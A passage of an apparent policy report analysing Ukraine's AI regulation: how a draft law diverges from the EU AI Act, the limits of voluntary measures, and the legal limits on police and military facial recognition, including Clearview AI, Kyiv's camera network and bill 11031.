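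Some departures from the EU text look less deliberate. The AI Act bans systems that exploit people's age, disability or poverty if they distort behaviour in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm. The draft bans exploiting these vulnerabilities without mentioning harm, so it could reach much further. The draft also allows emotion recognition at work only for medical purposes, while the Act also allows it for safety. Exporters would then face two similar laws with different limits, which alignment should prevent.

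### Whether voluntary tools protect people in the meantime

The ministry's figures show some interest in the voluntary tools. The sandbox received 90 applications in its first year, and 15 products passed an audit by 23 experts, according to dev.ua. Fourteen technology companies, including Grammarly and SoftServe, formed an organisation for the ethical use of AI. These numbers are respectable for a country at war but small compared with the more than 240 AI companies that European Pravda counts in Ukraine.

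They also measure participation and show very little about protection. Companies that volunteer for an audit are probably more careful than average, and those most likely to harm people can decline. The human-rights assessment was supposed to be the starting point for other tools, but under the government's draft operational plan for 2026–2028 it is not due online until December 2027. The plan also sets a target of testing at least 200 projects in a permanent sandbox by June 2028, but making the sandbox permanent depends on new legislation.

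The ministry wrote in 2024 that it had no better tool than guidance for the time being, and it never claimed that guidance could replace a law. In a survey it cited, 45% of Ukrainians thought a law on AI was necessary, 14% opposed one, and the rest were undecided. The ministry also pointed out that data-protection law already covers automated decisions with legal consequences, so AI is not wholly unregulated in the first stage. How much this helps the rejected job applicant depends on how well that law works, and parliament's own researchers have warned that it needs reform.

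Yet a statute would not necessarily protect people much sooner. Under the May draft, the bans would take effect six months after publication and most other duties after a year. Conformity assessments, registration and fines would start two years after those duties. If parliament passed the draft at the government's target date of December 2028, the regulator could not impose a fine until about December 2031. The right to an explanation would take effect two years earlier, which would help the applicant, but during those two years companies could ignore their duties without being fined. The sandbox is useful here because the officials and experts who audit products now will know more when a binding law arrives.

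### Copying a law that the EU is changing

The EU signed its "omnibus" amendments to the AI Act in early July 2026. They postponed the high-risk duties for listed uses such as hiring from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI in products that already need safety checks from August 2027 to August 2028. Kaprytsia points out that the duties to tell people when they are dealing with AI and to mark generated content took effect on schedule on 2 August 2026.

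A Ukrainian copy of the AI Act from 2024 would already have the wrong dates, which supports the case for waiting. Viktoriia Podhorna, another member of the digital committee, recalled a leading expert on the drafting of the Act telling her that it would need revision every two years, and she thought even that was too slow. Because a law finished in 2028 could already be out of date, she suggested that Ukraine change its rules at the same time as the EU and perhaps cover more, including job losses caused by AI.

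But the delay is weak evidence that the EU is abandoning the Act. The risk categories survived, and the Commission has begun to use its powers. It has sent requests for information to OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies, according to InternetUA's interview with Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, *Євросоюз хоче суворіших правил для штучного інтелекту* (2026). Virkkunen expects countries that now refuse to regulate AI to return to the question fairly soon. Kachka also doubted that the omnibus meant real deregulation. He expected the EU to replace some rules with others, because existing rules are very hard to give up.

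He proposed building on the parts of EU law that change slowly, such as data protection, consumer protection and fundamental rights. He called the AI Act a "façade" law that the EU would probably modify, and said Ukraine could have its own model as long as it was compatible with the European one. This is a sensible way to write a law that has to last, though it leaves open how much difference the Commission will accept when it checks Ukraine's compliance. With a target of December 2028, Ukraine is also unlikely to impose high-risk duties before the EU does, which was one of the fears.

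### Where Dvorovyi's argument fits

Dvorovyi has not taken a position on these proposals in his writing on platforms, so his view of them can only be inferred. He shares the ministry's worry about weak regulators, but he probably would not consider voluntary promises enough, since he is helping to draft a binding DSA law and in 2025 co-wrote a defence of compulsory risk assessments for the largest platforms. He is also concerned with users' rights, while the ministry wants to give businesses time.

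Dvorovyi and Kostenko both object to copying the AI Act mechanically, but for nearly opposite reasons. Kostenko thinks the European rules themselves suit Ukraine badly, while Dvorovyi objects to applying them before accession, without the European institutions that make them work. Nothing in Dvorovyi's argument supports Rudyk's wish for a lighter law either.

His reasoning applies most directly to the May draft. The draft's rules for hiring systems mostly bind companies that a Ukrainian authority can reach, but its chapter on general-purpose models gives a Ukrainian regulator the role that the Commission has in the EU. Foreign providers would have to report serious incidents to that regulator, and independent experts would have to test the most powerful models before their release in Ukraine. The Ukrainian government would set its own threshold for which models count as most powerful, so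 the same American model could fall under the strictest rules in Ukraine but not in Poland. If the provider refused to cooperate, the regulator's only remaining option would be the kind of ban that Dvorovyi fears for platforms.

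## The dispute over biometric surveillance and security exemptions

Dvorovyi seems to have published nothing on facial recognition, police cameras or the defence exemption. Others have raised concerns about them in Ukraine, including his colleague Tetiana Avdieieva, who criticised the state's wartime use of Clearview AI, an American search engine for faces. She told *TIME* magazine that she did not want Ukraine's authorities to get "the reputation of the guys who use very intrusive and abusive services", which someone could later turn against activists and civil society. The League of Ukrainian Canadians republished the *TIME* article as *Ukraine's 'Secret Weapon' Against Russia Is a Controversial U.S. Tech Company*.

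Once Ukraine joins the EU, the AI Act will sharply limit how Ukrainian police can use facial recognition, but it will not apply to purely military systems. Police and military uses are hard to separate in Ukraine because soldiers and police already share some tools.

### What the AI Act lets police do with faces

The EU AI Act's strict rules cover remote biometric identification, which checks people against a database without their active involvement, typically as when a metro camera compares every passenger with a list of wanted people. The Act largely does not regulate one-to-one checks, such as a phone comparing its owner's face with a stored template before unlocking.

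The Act bans AI systems that build or expand face databases by indiscriminately scraping images from the internet or CCTV footage. Clearview built its product in much this way, collecting pictures from social media and the open web, and claimed to have more than 10 billion faces when Ukraine began using it, according to ZME Science's *Ukraine is using AI facial recognition*. A lawyer could argue that the ban does not cover an officer who only searches a finished database, because searching is not scraping. Data-protection law is a separate obstacle, and authorities in Italy, Greece, France and the Netherlands have fined Clearview under it.

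Police may not use live identification in public places unless it is strictly necessary for one of three purposes:

- a targeted search for a missing person, or for a victim of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation
- preventing a specific and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack
- finding or identifying a suspect in a serious crime on the Act's list, such as murder, sabotage or war crimes, if it carries a maximum sentence of at least four years

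Even then, the police must first assess the effect on people's rights, register the system and get approval from a judge or an independent authority. In an emergency, they can start at once and apply for approval within 24 hours. If the judge or authority refuses, they must stop and delete the data. They may not make a decision that harms someone legally based only on a match.

These exceptions apply only in countries that have passed a law permitting them. If Ukraine joined the EU without one, its police could not lawfully use live identification, even to find a kidnapped child. Parliament has to decide which exceptions it wants, so translating the Act would not be enough. A stand-by law would be a natural place for that decision.

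Searches of recorded footage are high-risk but legal. To search for a particular suspect or convicted person, police need authorisation within 48 hours. They do not need it to make the first identification of an unknown suspect from facts directly linked to the crime, such as a picture of the burglar leaving the flat. They may not search recordings indiscriminately, with no link to a crime, a threat or a missing person. Searching a live feed after a short delay does not count as searching recordings.

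### Clearview AI and the camera networks

In Ukrinform's *Clearview CEO Hoan Ton-That*, Clearview's chief executive says he asked almost everyone he knew for a contact in Ukraine after the full-scale invasion in February 2022. He says he got a letter to officials offering the software for free, and they spoke by video in early March. This is the seller's account, but the defence ministry did adopt the software. Its reported uses included identifying the dead, exposing Russian attackers and vetting people at checkpoints.

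Civilian bodies also use it. According to *Ukraine* (2026), a profile of AI in criminal justice by Oxford University's Blavatnik School of Government, investigators use it to identify suspects, and the prosecutor's office for Crimea has reportedly used it to find Ukrainian children whom Russia took from orphanages and placed with Russian families. The search for these children is the strongest argument for the technology. The AI Act is meant to allow this kind of search, although Clearview's scraped database would remain a problem.

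The risk from a false match is greatest at a checkpoint, where a soldier has little time and may be afraid of the person in the car. Screenshot Media's *Ukraine begins using Clearview AI's facial recognition technology against Russia* reports that critics warned an error there could get a civilian killed. Albert Fox Cahn, who runs an American organisation that campaigns against surveillance, expected the technology to harm the people it was meant to help.

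Ukraine began piloting its Safe City camera network in 2012, before it started using Clearview. By 2024 the network had about two cameras for every 1,000 people. In the larger cities, the software recognises faces and number plates as people and cars pass, and in some it alerts the police automatically. According to the Blavatnik profile, police said in 2021 that the cameras helped in about 30% of criminal investigations. That figure covers ordinary footage as well as face matching, so it is weak evidence for the value of facial recognition.

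CEDEM's *Cameras with facial recognition on city streets. Is it legal?* describes how Kyiv's system works. A camera in the underground takes 10 to 30 pictures a second, picks the best five and sends them to a server. The software can compare faces with a police database of offenders, and the data centre keeps the information for a month. A city company administers the system, while the interior ministry and the Security Service of Ukraine develop the algorithms.

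CEDEM also cites a television report that such systems can identify a missing child with up to 95% accuracy. Even if that figure is right, most alerts could still be false. Suppose a station scans 50,000 passengers a day for one child and the software wrongly flags one passenger in a thousand. The police would get about 50 false alerts a day and at most a few correct ones. An officer therefore has to check each alert before stopping anyone, and the city needs to publish the false-alarm rate as well as the success rate.

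Chinese-made Hikvision and Dahua cameras account for 74% of the network's hardware, and Ukrainian authorities fear that Russia is hacking them for intelligence. Human Rights Watch has criticised the lack of safeguards against abuse, citing cases in which police officers and operators had unauthorised access to personal data. The case for stricter control therefore rests on security as well as privacy, since cameras that operators can misuse may also be open to enemy exploitation.

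### The bill on a unified video-monitoring system

Bill 11031, introduced in February 2024 by seven members of parliament from the president's party, Servant of the People, would have brought these networks into a unified national system for monitoring public security. The interior minister, Ihor Klymenko, asked parliament to pass it, according to the regional news site expert.in.ua.

The bill sensibly proposed common technical requirements and rules for exchanging data between agencies, which separate city systems lack. But it would also have connected the cameras to the state's biometric identification system and to registers of citizens, vehicles and taxpayers, as Biometric Update's *Ukraine prepares law to unify its biometric surveillance systems* reports. The data for identifying a person would have included name, date of birth, home address, a digital facial image and a vehicle's registration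 number, according to ITC.ua's *Big Brother is watching you*.

The permitted purposes were very broad. According to Centre UA's summary, *Draft bill # 11031 of February 20, 2024*, the state could monitor individuals in the interests of national and public security, economic well-being or human rights. These purposes closely resemble the legitimate aims in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life, but Article 8 also requires the state to show that the particular interference is necessary. The AI Act's three exceptions are far narrower than any of these purposes.

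The Institute of Mass Information, a Ukrainian media organisation, thought the wording would legalise the uncontrolled use of AI to analyse all public camera footage in real time. In UNN's *Lawyer on the draft law on video monitoring*, Iryna Korzhenkova, a lawyer at the Center for Joint Action, was more worried about leaks and the interior ministry's growing power. *The Legal Regulation of the Facial Recognition and Real-Time Remote Biometric Identification* (2025), a comparison of Ukrainian and Czech law, also concludes that passing the bill would risk violating human rights.

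It is unclear what happened to the bill. The Blavatnik profile describes it as still under consideration in June 2026 and, in the same paragraph, as withdrawn on 3 September 2025. According to the law-enforcement committee's report on the session, parliament removed 18 bills from consideration between September 2025 and January 2026, which is consistent with a withdrawal but does not prove that this bill was among them. On 14 October 2025 the committee's deputy chair, Maksym Pavliuk, who had co-sponsored the bill, told EU officials that he was working on a unified video-monitoring system and mentioned protecting personal data in such systems. Probably the original bill was withdrawn and its sponsors are still pursuing the idea.

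Parliament's legislative plan for 2026 includes a different law, on the state's biometric records. In a 2026 study of biometric data, parliament's Research Service found that Ukraine has no rules on automated facial recognition in public places. The Service proposes that the new law define exceptional grounds for using the technology, limit when and where it can be used, and require a permit and a human rights impact assessment. Courts would control access in criminal cases, the system would log every search, and the parliamentary ombudsman would get special powers over state biometric systems. The European Commission wants clear rules on police access, storage periods and proportionate use, but it has not asked Ukraine for a separate biometric law.

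This would be a much better starting point than bill 11031. It would also be useful before accession, because Ukrainian authorities run the cameras and a Ukrainian court or ombudsman can control them. Dvorovyi objects to copying EU platform law on the grounds that a national regulator cannot do the Commission's job. That objection hardly applies here, though his concern about weak regulators does.

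### What "exclusively" military means

The AI Act's exclusion for military, defence and national-security AI depends on a system's purpose, not on who owns it. The exclusion covers a private contractor running drone-targeting software for the army, but an army hospital that uses AI to choose staff is not exempt just because it belongs to the army.

The military purpose must also be exclusive. If a company sells one system for both battlefield reconnaissance and police work, the Act applies to it. If the army lends a military system to the police, even temporarily, the Act applies to the police use, and whoever uses it that way must make sure it complies. The army can keep using its own copy for defence. The Security Service's part in developing the algorithms would therefore not exempt cameras in Kyiv that are used to find ordinary offenders.

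Ukraine's White Paper excludes the defence sector from its proposed regulation. This is understandable in wartime, but exempting a sector is less precise than exempting a purpose. The defence ministry may use AI for civilian tasks, and the police may acquire a tool that originated in the army. A future law that exempted "the defence sector" without defining it could leave both uses outside civilian control, whereas the AI Act would cover them.

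The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, sets different security exemptions in its convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Ukraine signed the convention on 15 May 2025, according to a 2026 article by Oleh Zaiarnyi, a Ukrainian information-law scholar. The convention excludes national defence. States also need not apply it to activities that protect their national-security interests, but those activities must still respect international human-rights law and democratic institutions.

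The convention still covers police work. It requires states to protect privacy, ensure accountability and give people a way to challenge serious violations. It binds a country only after ratification and, unlike the AI Act, has no detailed list of permitted face searches. Ukraine could therefore ratify it and still have no rule on how long a city may keep a passenger's facial data. Zaiarnyi is particularly concerned about biometric surveillance in public places because it can discourage people from protesting or expressing their beliefs.

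### From a checkpoint to a city camera

Suppose Ukraine is already in the EU. Soldiers at a checkpoint outside Kharkiv photograph drivers with a tablet and compare the photos with a list of suspected Russian saboteurs. As long as they use the system only for this purpose, the AI Act does not apply, even if a private company runs the software.

The police then ask the soldiers to look for burglars too, and add their own list, so the system no longer has an exclusively military purpose. The ban on live remote identification may still not apply, because a driver who stops and looks into a tablet is arguably taking an active part. But police use of the system now falls under the Act, and data-protection law requires a legal basis for comparing every driver with the police list.

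A year later the city connects the same software to cameras at metro entrances. Passengers take no active part, so this is clearly remote identification. The police can search live footage for a kidnapped child if Ukrainian law permits it and a judge agrees, but not for an ordinary burglar, because burglary is not on the Act's list of serious crimes. They could use a recording from the burgled building to identify an unknown suspect, but they would need authorisation to trace a named suspect's movements through a month of metro footage.

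Recruitment officers might want to use the cameras to find men avoiding mobilisation. The defence ministry could argue that mobilisation is a defence purpose. But if the police run the search to enforce criminal law, it is law enforcement, and draft evasion is not on the list either. A court would probably have to decide where the boundary lies. The case is plausible, since a committee of Kyiv City Council has backed giving officials from law-enforcement bodies and military formations access to data from the city's cameras.

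The photographs from the checkpoint are a separate problem. The AI Act mainly regulates systems, so a rule on AI alone would not stop the army from handing its whole archive to the police. The Research Service's proposed ban on using biometric data for a new purpose without a separate legal basis would help prevent this. Police could then use the software in the city without also receiving the photographs of every driver.

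### Wartime freedom or lasting safeguards

Supporters of a wide exemption can make a good case. Soldiers cannot wait for a judge while a suspected saboteur drives away, and publishing details of a system may help Russia avoid it. The EU's treaties leave national security to the member states, as does the AI Act. CEDEM's *Case Study Ukraine* (2023) found that most of the biometric and counter-terrorism technologies in use did not yet seem to have severe effects on activists, journalists or human-rights defenders. Ton-That makes a more self-interested argument, that people appreciate facial recognition when their own lives are at stake.

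But CEDEM also found technical and legal weaknesses, and a study from March 2023 cannot show how the state will use the tools after the war. An agency that has relied on a system for years will not readily give it up. An analysis that The Republic of Agora (2024) republished therefore recommends public debate about wartime surveillance powers and high standards of transparency for any that continue in peacetime. Leaks of facial data are also harder to remedy than leaks of passwords, because the people affected cannot change their faces.

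Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights is another test of these arguments. An interference with private life must have a legitimate aim, a clear basis in law and a pressing need, and it must go no further than the aim justifies. A state at war can suspend some of these guarantees under Article 15, as Ukraine gave notice of doing in 2022, but only as far as the situation strictly requires. The justification for suspending them weakens as the danger recedes, even if parliament has not formally ended martial law.

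The European Court of Human Rights applied Article 8 to facial recognition in *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023). Nikolay Glukhin had travelled on the Moscow metro with a cardboard figure of a jailed protester. Police apparently identified him from pictures on Telegram, then used live facial recognition to find and arrest him in the metro. The Court strongly doubted that Russian law was precise enough. It found that using such intrusive technology against a peaceful protester over a minor offence was incompatible with a democratic society.

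Ukraine's present practice looks weakest on legality. The Kyiv regional council governs its video-analytics system through its own regulation, adopted in 2019 and revised in May 2024. The European Court can accept rules below the level of a statute if people can read them and foresee their effects. But Ukraine's constitution requires parliament to set the guarantees of people's rights by statute, and the Research Service found no national rules on face matching in public. In a 2023 thesis on facial recognition in Ukraine, Anna Liudva argues that the lack of legal safeguards puts the legitimacy of its use in doubt. A broad exemption would not fix this, because it would only remove rules.

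The wide exemption is much easier to justify as necessary near the front. Identifying a saboteur at a checkpoint is urgent, and less intrusive methods may fail. The same argument is much weaker for scanning every metro passenger in a city far from the fighting, especially to find a thief. Safeguards need not prevent urgent uses, since the AI Act lets police start in urgent cases and request authorisation within 24 hours. The Act also keeps police registrations in a non-public part of its database, which partly addresses the concern about secrecy.

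Whether biometric surveillance is proportionate depends on details such as how long the system keeps data. A checkpoint system that deletes non-matching faces within minutes is less intrusive than one that stores them for years, even if both catch the same saboteurs. The strictest safeguards could also backfire. If a small office of judges had to approve hundreds of searches a day, the judges might approve every request without reading it, and the wait could delay police in finding missing people.

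The better option is to exempt only genuinely military use and to require a new decision before any tool or its data passes to the police. That decision should require a legal basis, an accuracy test in the new setting and deletion of data the police do not need. Wartime powers over civilians should expire on a fixed date unless parliament renews them. Soldiers at a checkpoint could then keep working as they do now, and Avdieieva's fear that the same tools will later be used to persecute activists would be much less likely to come true.
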